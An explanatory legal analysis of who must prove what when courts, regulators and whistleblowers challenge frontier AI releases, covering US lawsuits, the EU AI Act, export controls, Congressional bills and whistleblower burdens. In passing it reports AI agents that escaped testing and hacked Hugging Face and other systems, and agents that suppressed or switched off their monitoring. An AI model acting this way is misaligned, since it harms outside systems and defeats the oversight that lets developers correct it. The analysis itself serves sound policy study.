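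The nonprofits must then show that each company's conduct is unlawful or unfair. According to Athrappully, they rely on three public policies: developing advanced AI safely, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that stops an AI developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted on its own. The law removes that defence, but the nonprofits must still prove what the companies did and why it was wrong.

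The evidence against the five companies is uneven. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs, begins with four incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. Two of the four involved OpenAI's models and two involved Anthropic's. Against the other three companies, the opening pages rely on general warnings, such as Elon Musk's remark that AI could destroy civilisation and Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgement that superhuman AI raises safety concerns.

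The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. These statements may not prove what an injunction requires, because Amodei was estimating how AI as a whole will turn out. A judge deciding whether to stop the next model needs to know how much that model adds to the risk, and over what period.

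Under Posner's formula, a 25 per cent chance of a vast harm would easily justify an order, but only if the order would remove most of that chance. Foreign developers could continue, and so could any American company the nonprofits did not sue. The companies can argue that the freeze would mainly change who builds the next model. The nonprofits can reply that these five are the companies closest to building it, and that no court stops a dangerous practice everywhere at once.

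The requested order also depends on a measurement that nobody has defined. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than the old one, so a judge would need to decide which abilities count. The ceiling would also differ by company, since each could keep releasing models up to the level of its own best one. California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to regulate an industry, as an appeals court did in 2007 in a case about nursing home staffing. The companies will almost certainly cite that case. In early December, the lawsuit seeking the freeze was still in its first weeks, and no judge had ruled on the request.

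### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, in the same court and partly under the same law. His case is about how the company tested its models. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment".

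This test itself harmed outsiders, unlike a careless test that hides a danger from the people deciding on a release. Bonta can therefore argue that the flaw endangered the public directly, without having to show that OpenAI would have made a different release decision.

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). To prove deception, he has to compare what the company said with what it did. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant supervision (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over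 Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI's logs contain such signs, this part of the case would not depend on any prediction about AI.

The nuisance claim is harder to prove. In California, a public nuisance must interfere with the public's rights both substantially and unreasonably, and judges consider whether the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. OpenAI is likely to respond that this was safety testing, without which nobody would learn what its models can do. The judge would then have to consider whether OpenAI could have obtained the same information more safely. The company has since moved to more isolated test environments, which suggests that it could have and so helps Bonta's case.

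Those improvements also give OpenAI a defence. An injunction is meant to prevent future conduct, so Californian judges refuse one if they see no reasonable probability that the wrong will happen again. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Pusateri as saying that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. He also said that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That does not answer the claim, since a practice can be unfair even if every competitor follows it, but it may influence what a judge considers a reasonable order. Bonta can point to OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

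Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which would not deter a company of this size. But a court can instead count misleading statements. In a case about pelvic implants, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in 2022, counting thousands of deceptive marketing materials as violations. On that basis, a million misled users could lead to $2.5 billion in penalties. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of these claims.

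### Proving a violation once and safety many times

In three of the four suits, the plaintiffs have asked for orders that would move the burden of proof to the companies. Florida would have to show once that OpenAI probably broke the law, and OpenAI would then need an outsider's approval for every new model. Some of the eight states would require OpenAI to demonstrate alignment before building any self-improving model. The nonprofits want a halt until safety measures catch up. The companies would presumably have to ask the court to lift it, since a party seeking to change an injunction normally has to show that circumstances have changed.

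Such an order would also be easy for a state to enforce. To punish OpenAI for ignoring it, Florida would have to prove only that the company had trained a model without approval, not that the model was dangerous.

US law already has orders of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, found that POM Wonderful had misled customers by advertising that its pomegranate juice could treat or prevent heart disease and other illnesses. It ordered the company not to make such claims without two randomised clinical trials to support them. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Commission could require one trial but had not justified requiring two. Once the agency had proved the deception, POM had to be able to prove any new claim of this kind before making it.

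The comparison supports one part of Florida's motion well. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled the public could require good evidence before the company again calls ChatGPT safe. But the order against POM left that company free to sell juice. Orders that stop OpenAI from developing a model restrict the product itself, not just the company's claims about it, so a judge should expect a stronger connection between the violation and the remedy.

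POM also knew what evidence it had to produce, because doctors agree on what a randomised trial is, whereas there is no agreed test that would demonstrate alignment. In its October review, METR thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but that the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. A strict judge would treat such a report as a failure, which would turn the order into a ban. A lenient judge might accept it, and the order would then add little to what some developers already do. None of the plaintiffs' demands, as reported, specifies how strong the evidence must be, although that could matter more than who has to provide it.

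A judge could limit the danger of a permanent ban by putting an end date on the order or by letting the company return to court as soon as an agreed test exists. The judge could also require specific precautions, such as isolated test environments and monitoring that agents cannot switch off. An outsider could check these precautions without deciding whether a model is safe.

### The EU's presumption

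Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance who must show what. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that they will.

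The developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks despite its size. It has to submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments with the notification, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the group. A developer can also ask the Commission to reconsider a decision to place its model in the group, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons. For models below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can designate a model because of its abilities, number of users or other criteria.

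The presumption triggers duties to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft, but it does not block release. Putting the burden of proof on the company is easier to justify than it would be if losing the argument meant a ban, because a company that loses only has to do more work before and after release.

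Critics object that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 paper on compute thresholds that the relationship between computing and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can now build more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers may inherit much of its skill. Defenders usually reply that the amount is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, and that both sides can correct a wrong classification, the developer by rebutting the presumption and the Commission by designating smaller models.

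### What the Commission must show

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, so a developer cannot defeat a challenge simply by withholding evidence.

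To make a developer add safeguards, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard is well short of proof that the model would cause a disaster. The Commission may also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", a vaguer condition. Before doing so, it can open talks with the company and accept binding promises instead. Under the Act these measures are requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine.

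The Commission can impose a restriction without first persuading a judge. A developer that disagrees has to go to the EU's courts afterwards, where the Commission would have to defend its reasoning and evidence. The restriction would normally stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it, and to get a suspension the developer would have to show that it faced serious and irreparable damage. In the US suits, the state has to persuade a judge before anything stops.

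For developers, the weakness of this arrangement is that one institution investigates, decides and fines. Supporters of tougher rules complain instead that the Commission normally intervenes after a model is on the market, which may be too late for a model with published weights.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export rules to bar foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, without going to court. The Commerce Department runs most US controls on exports of commercial technology. According to Anthropic's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company halted access that day, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

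Neither The News International nor CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which also mentions the suspension, reports that the government had to make any finding before imposing it, or that Anthropic had to pass any test before the government lifted it. Export law requires few public findings or tests. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on export controls, officials can require a licence for a technology they think threatens national security, and a company that wants one has to satisfy them. The Act also exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agency actions, so a company can generally challenge one only by arguing that it breaks the Constitution or exceeds the agency's powers.

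This power lets officials act the same day they learn that a model can do something dangerous, without explaining the danger to people who might exploit it. But a company in Anthropic's position may not know what evidence would end the suspension, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government had a good reason. The power is also poorly suited to the problem because it concerns foreign access, while a model that escapes its developer's control is just as dangerous in American hands.

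### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several more specific bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer would have to take part before deploying such a model and give the department whatever it requested, including the model's code, training data and weights. Developers that didn't comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

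The developer would have to show that it had co-operated, but not that its model was safe. A model could do badly in the tests and still go on sale, because the bill makes participation the condition of release and leaves any permanent licensing system to later legislation. The department would tell Congress what it had learned and propose rules. People who want dangerous models kept off the market can fairly say that this is too weak. Developers can object that it is too intrusive, since a government store of the most advanced models' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Still, the government would have its own evidence about a model, whereas challengers elsewhere have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

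The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in summer 2026, would go further. It would give the government authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International. The government would have to act first, as in the Anthropic plan described below, but CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the Anthropic plan weaker. The drawback of a general power to halt "dangerous" models is that a vaguer threshold leaves more to the judgment of the officials who apply it, and the June suspension gave developers a reason to worry about that.

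Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. According to CNA, citing Politico, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only in the face of a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other part of the government from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

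*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the framework behind the draft would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. They would have to test their models, publish the results and let registered evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The company could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

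The draft, as reported, puts the whole burden of proof on the government, and the word "imminent" makes that burden heavy. The companies' own warnings would help to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable, but proving that it was imminent would be harder. In September, according to CNA, Amodei warned that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six to twelve months. A judge might well decide that a danger six months away is not imminent. The reported draft also does not specify how probable the harm must be. If a 1 per cent chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack counts as a "risk" of one, the threshold is much lower than it sounds. The government would almost never meet it if the harm had to be more likely than not.

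The News International notes that the draft's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people are high, and that the companies behind the draft would be subject to them. Baker Botts says that none of the incidents leading developers have disclosed caused damage on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore not have justified a suspension by itself, and the Commerce Department would have had to argue that the same models were about to do something far worse. The thresholds closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to determine what a developer has to assess and report, while the draft would use them to determine when anyone could stop the developer.

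An inconclusive evaluation would have no effect under the draft. An evaluator who could not rule out a severe danger would not have to report it within 72 hours, because the duty applies only to risks the evaluator has found. Companies would be free to release a model in this situation, in which Anthropic, under its 2025 policy, added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

There are good arguments for involving a judge. A public hearing forces officials to justify their decision, and it protects a developer from a government that dislikes it for unrelated reasons. Anthropic has reason to care about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the suspension. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. The proposal's effect on the states is more contentious. It would override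 some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and Democrats in Congress have resisted similar proposals.

The table lists who would have to show what under each of these powers. It omits the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is less specific.

| Power | Who must show something | What they must show | Whom they must convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption above 10²⁵ calculations | Developer | That the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | European Commission |
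| EU demand for more safeguards | Commission | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | EU courts, if the developer challenges it |
| EU restriction or withdrawal | Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate | EU courts, if the developer challenges it |
| US export licence | Developer | That officials should allow foreign access | Commerce Department |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developer | That it has taken part in federal testing | Department of Energy |
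| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal judge, in advance |

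## What a whistleblower must show

Officials and judges who could stop a release often learn about a bad review from an employee, whom the company can dismiss. People tend to confuse two issues in whistleblower law. Whether the law protects a report depends on what the employee had reason to believe when she made it, while whether the company punished her for it depends on the company's reasons.

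A whistleblower normally does not have to prove that a flaw in a safety review changed the decision to release the model, either to support her report or to show that she was punished for it. An evaluator who sees managers cut a test short cannot know what the full test would have found, and she is seldom present when the leadership decides. If she had to prove the flaw's effect first, she would have to complete the investigation that her report was meant to start. Such a rule would also fail an employee whose warning worked, because if the company held the model back, there would be no bad release for her to point to. The flaw's effect on the release matters even less in a dispute over punishment, since a company can dismiss someone for a mistaken report as easily as for a correct one.

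### Which reports SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that such laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

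SB 53 filled part of the gap with a new section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces. It protects a "covered employee" who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. Reasonable cause requires facts that would lead a sensible person in the employee's position to the same belief.

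Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. Other employees can use the general whistleblower law, which covers reports that a developer has broken SB 53. Contractors generally have neither protection, though developers often hire them to test models.

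The employee must also have reported to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. The two former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators would probably need to show that they had also told someone on the list.

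Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person reporting monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel. But LawAI notes that if her name leaks and the company punishes her, she has no claim under section 1107.1 unless she also had reasonable cause. Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because the company can say that it did not know who had complained.

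### Who has to explain a dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They say almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. An employer rarely writes down that it is punishing a whistleblower, and it can usually find another reason.

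SB 53 divides the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, meaning that it played some part even if other reasons would have been enough. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". Lawyers call this the same-action defence, and it applies an outcome test to the dismissal instead of the release.

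Suppose a jury thinks it 70 per cent likely that an employee's report contributed to her dismissal, and 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If she had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, she would lose, because the chance of that is only 40 per cent. Under SB 53 she wins, because she has shown that the report contributed, and 60 per cent falls short of clear and convincing evidence that the company would have dismissed her anyway.

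She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one giving her job back while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, but LawAI notes that the state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

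### Murray v. UBS

California borrowed this division of the burden from federal law. The leading case concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor twice, in December 2011 and January 2012, that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor had recently given him a strong review but recommended removing him from the job, and UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (Wiessner, 2025) reports that UBS said it was cutting costs and had eliminated thousands of jobs.

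Murray won at trial, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ordered a new trial because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), it held that an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of their report, even without hostility, so a whistleblower does not have to prove hostility. UBS and business groups warned that innocent employers would lose. The Court answered that the same-action defence protects them, and that Congress had deliberately given employers less protection here than in ordinary discrimination cases.

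The case went back to the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict a second time in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. Two of the three appeals judges held that the report must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. They worried that jurors might have found for Murray because whistleblowing generally gets people fired, or because it had changed how UBS dismissed him. For example, a company might consult a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower it was going to dismiss anyway. Judge Pérez, dissenting, thought that no reasonable juror would have understood the instruction that way.

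Both sides in that court agreed that the report must have made the dismissal more likely, so their disagreement, which UBS later called "pure semantics", is narrower than it looks. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, and in such a case the wording could decide the result. In his appeal to the Supreme Court (*Murray v UBS Securities Petition*, 2025), Murray counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the looser wording, including the one for California. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, a judge ordered a retrial in February 2026 and the parties settled in March, 14 years after Murray first sued. None of these rulings binds California's courts on the meaning of SB 53, though those courts may look to them for guidance.

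### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would use the same burden-of-proof rules as Sarbanes-Oxley. It would protect contractors and former staff as well as employees. A whistleblower would need a reasonable belief that someone had broken a federal law on AI, that poor security might let an outsider steal advanced AI, or that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger. A whistleblower who won would get double back pay, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

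Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

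Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's protection. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that removed SB 53's duties on developers, employees would have no breaches of those duties to report.

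### The EU directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires less proof of retaliation from the employee than either US text. Under Article 21, she has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm, such as a dismissal. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. According to the directive's preamble, the employer should have to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report, because employers are better able to document their decisions.

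The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, and the employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors, and a whistleblower's relatives who work in the same field. It sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

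| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee must reasonably believe | That there is a specific danger of catastrophe, or that the developer broke SB 53 | That a company broke federal law, left advanced AI open to theft or ignored a substantial and specific danger | That someone broke, or is very likely to break, EU law in a listed area |
| What she must show about her dismissal | That the report was a contributing factor | That the report was a contributing factor | Only that it followed the report |
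| What the employer must then prove | That it would have dismissed her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | That it would have dismissed her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | That it had duly justified grounds, to the standard in national law |

*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, would move the federal bill towards the European rule. If an employer acted against someone within 90 days of a report, the court would presume that the report was the reason. Murray lost his job well within that time, so the presumption would have spared him the argument over what "contributing factor" means. Employers can object that a worker who expects to be dismissed could file a report to gain the presumption. An employer could still rebut the presumption by showing that it had planned the dismissal before the report.

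### How often claims succeed

Complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and many similar laws go first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department. The table totals OSHA's published outcomes for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest figures on its website in May 2026. The first three laws in the table divide the burden of proof as SB 53 does, but the general workplace safety law does not.

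| Law | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (fraud) | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) |
| Aviation safety | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) |
| Railway safety | 1,318 | 20 (2%) | 168 (13%) | 895 (68%) |
| General workplace safety | 12,957 | 105 (1%) | 3,443 (27%) | 6,966 (54%) |

The employees withdrew most of the remaining complaints or took them to a federal court before OSHA had ruled.

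OSHA almost never finds for the employee, and employees do no better under the three laws with the lighter burden than under the ordinary burden. The lighter burden may still help, because the laws attract different kinds of complaint and strong cases may settle or go to court, as Murray's did. The figures also reflect the quality of the investigations. When the Labor Department's inspector general audited a year of cases ending in October 2009, about 80 per cent of the investigations fell short on at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

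Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases and found that employees won 3.6 per cent at OSHA and 6.5 per cent before the Labor Department's judges. Many lost because a decision-maker ruled that the law did not cover their report or their employer, without considering why the employer had dismissed them. The burden shift can help only employees whose reports the law protects, and SB 53 is strict about which reports qualify. OSHA's record is only a rough guide to an employee's chances under SB 53, though, because she can sue directly in a California court.

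### An evaluator who loses her job

Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco works for a large developer whose safety framework promises four weeks of tests on whether a model can help with biological weapons. Managers stop the tests after two weeks. She emails the head of safety to object, the company releases the model, and nobody is hurt. Six weeks after her email, the company dismisses her in what it calls a reorganisation.

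Under SB 53 she is almost certainly a covered employee, and the head of safety is a proper person to tell. The lack of resulting harm does not matter, because her protection depends on what she had reason to believe when she wrote. Her simplest argument is that the company broke its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. She needs only the framework and the test schedule to show reasonable cause.

She would find it harder to argue that she had reported a danger, because a shortened test leaves people unsure whether the model is dangerous without giving them reason to believe that it is. She would need more evidence, such as early results in which the model gave expert-level help. Reporting a danger might be her only argument if the framework had not promised a particular length of testing and the company had not published a misleading account of the tests.

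She would then point to the six weeks between her email and her dismissal, to any good performance reviews, and to messages in which managers complained about her. The company would have to prove that it would have cut her job anyway. A list of planned job cuts that already included hers before she sent the email would be strong evidence. If a manager had added her name after the email, the defence would probably fail.

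If the federal bill had been law, it would have helped her less on the first issue. No federal law required the tests, so she would have had to argue that stopping them was a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. A court might have accepted that argument if the company itself treated biological weapons as a serious risk of this model. But the bill would have protected her if she were a contractor, which SB 53 probably would not.

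If she worked in the company's Dublin office, she could rely on Irish law, which implements the directive. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models properly, so her email could count as a report of a breach. She would have to prove that she had sent it and that the company had dismissed her, and the company would then have to justify the dismissal. If there were no evidence about its reasons, she would win, whereas she would lose the same case in San Francisco.

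### If the danger is smaller

Now suppose the evaluator had reported that a model might help someone poison about ten people. That harm would fall below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not either if they happened in separate incidents.

This threshold applies to reports of danger but not to reports that the company broke the Act. If the framework promised the test, the evaluator has the same protection as before, however small the danger. If it did not, she must rely on section 1102.5 and identify another law the company may have broken, such as the ban on deceiving consumers. Otherwise, California law lets the company dismiss her for the report. The executive who raised child-safety concerns at OpenAI would probably face the same difficulty, because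 harm to individual children is not a catastrophe under SB 53.

An employee's protection depends on the danger she reasonably believed existed, and the Act requires only a risk of that harm, not a prediction that it will happen. An evaluator who thought ten deaths likely but had good grounds to fear a hundred could therefore qualify. A colleague who reasonably overestimated the danger would also be protected, but one who correctly put the worst case at 40 deaths would not, because that is below the Act's threshold. This gives employees a reason to stress the worst case in their reports.

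She would fare much better under the federal bill, since a danger to ten people could well count as substantial and specific. In Dublin she might fail to show a breach of the AI Act, whose testing duties for these models concern large-scale risks. But Irish law also protects reports that anyone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not someone has broken EU law. New York's whistleblower law likewise protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that the law can cover significant harm to a single person.

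## Whether the burden makes reviews more careful or less

An evaluator who reports a shortened test may keep her job, but the company has little reason to test more carefully next time unless it faces a penalty for carelessness. Economists estimate the expected penalty by multiplying the chance that someone discovers the flaw, the chance that a challenger then proves whatever else the law requires, and the size of the penalty. The company can compare the result with what it saves by being careless.

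### What a careless review costs

SB 53 has no outcome test and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is $500,000. If legislators added an outcome test that the state could meet one time in ten, the expected penalty would fall to $50,000.

Delay costs a large developer far more. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. Average weekly revenue grew from about $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion in 13 weeks, or by about $32 million a week. If delaying a model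 by a week delayed that growth by a week, Anthropic would take in about $32 million less in each following week until it caught up.

This estimate is rough because new models are not the only source of growth and a delay would also save some running costs. But even a tenth of it, $3.2 million, is more than six times the expected penalty without an outcome test and 64 times the expected penalty with one. For the expected penalty to match a $32 million loss at the same odds, the fine would have to be $64 million without an outcome test and $640 million with one.

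SB 53's fine is unlikely to make a large developer postpone a release, whether or not the Act has an outcome test, but it could lead one to fix something cheap. If a missing safety test would take two engineers a month and cost $100,000, a company that considered only money would run it to avoid an expected penalty of $500,000, but not one of $50,000.

With larger fines, the outcome test could decide whether a company waits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a court treated a skipped test as a violation until the company ran it, 90 days could cost $90 million. With the same 50 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $45 million, more than the estimated $32 million. If an outcome test were met one time in ten, the expected penalty would fall to $4.5 million. The bill contains no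 such test. Saxena reported in September that the bill was in committee and that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

Companies also care about things the formula omits, such as publicity, customers' trust and the risk of an injunction. The chance of discovery also depends on what a challenger must prove, because a lawyer who is paid only for winning will seldom investigate a case with a one-in-ten chance of success. If an outcome test also reduced the chance of discovery from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected penalty under SB 53 would be only $10,000.

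### How an outcome test affects care

Managers who cut safety testing from four weeks to two don't know what the other two weeks would have revealed, but they know that under an outcome test a challenger would have to prove it, probably without the data. Critics therefore argue that outcome tests give managers less reason to be careful when they decide how much testing to do. This effect is strongest for a company that would have ignored a bad result anyway.

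Legislators could make up for challengers' lower odds of winning by setting a bigger fine. A $10 million fine that challengers win one time in ten has the same expected value as a $1 million fine that they always win. But legislators have to be willing to set such fines, and California's legislators dropped a $10 million maximum from SB 53.

An outcome test also gives companies a reason to focus on the flaws most likely to change a decision. Suppose a challenger would have a 30 per cent chance of proving that a botched biological weapons test changed the decision, but only a 0.1 per cent chance for a mislabelled chart. With a $10 million fine and a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $1.5 million for the botched test and $5,000 for the chart, so the company concentrates on the test. If the law instead fined the company $1 million for every flaw discovered, the expected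 penalty would be $500,000 for each, and the company would have as much reason to check its charts as its tests.

Opponents of punishing every flaw expect staff to pad reports to cover every possible complaint and to stop volunteering weaknesses. The Midas Project's case over GPT-5.3-Codex relied heavily on what OpenAI had disclosed about its own review. A company that expected an automatic fine for each gap might have disclosed less.

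### Long environmental studies

For decades, US courts enforced procedural rules on agencies almost strictly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Damien Schiff and Charles Yates, lawyers who favour looser enforcement, trace this partly to a late change to the text of the National Environmental Policy Act. Senators replaced an official's "finding" about environmental effects with a "detailed statement", which made it easier for courts to treat the study as procedural. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that agencies had to comply strictly with those procedures.

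The studies became very long. In 2020, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, found that full impact statements finished between 2013 and 2018 averaged 661 pages, although its rules had said since 1978 that they should normally be under 150. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. The median was three and a half years, so a minority of very slow studies raised the average.

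Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to lawsuits. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents sue over only about one in 450 decisions under the Act, but most of those decisions concern minor matters that need no full study. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found in 2023 that 28 per cent of 355 large energy and transport projects had faced lawsuits before construction. Ruple and two other colleagues examined more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions in 2022 and blamed many delays on understaffing, unstable budgets and slow applicants. These studies count lawsuits and delays, so they can't show how many pages officials add because they fear lawsuits that are never filed.

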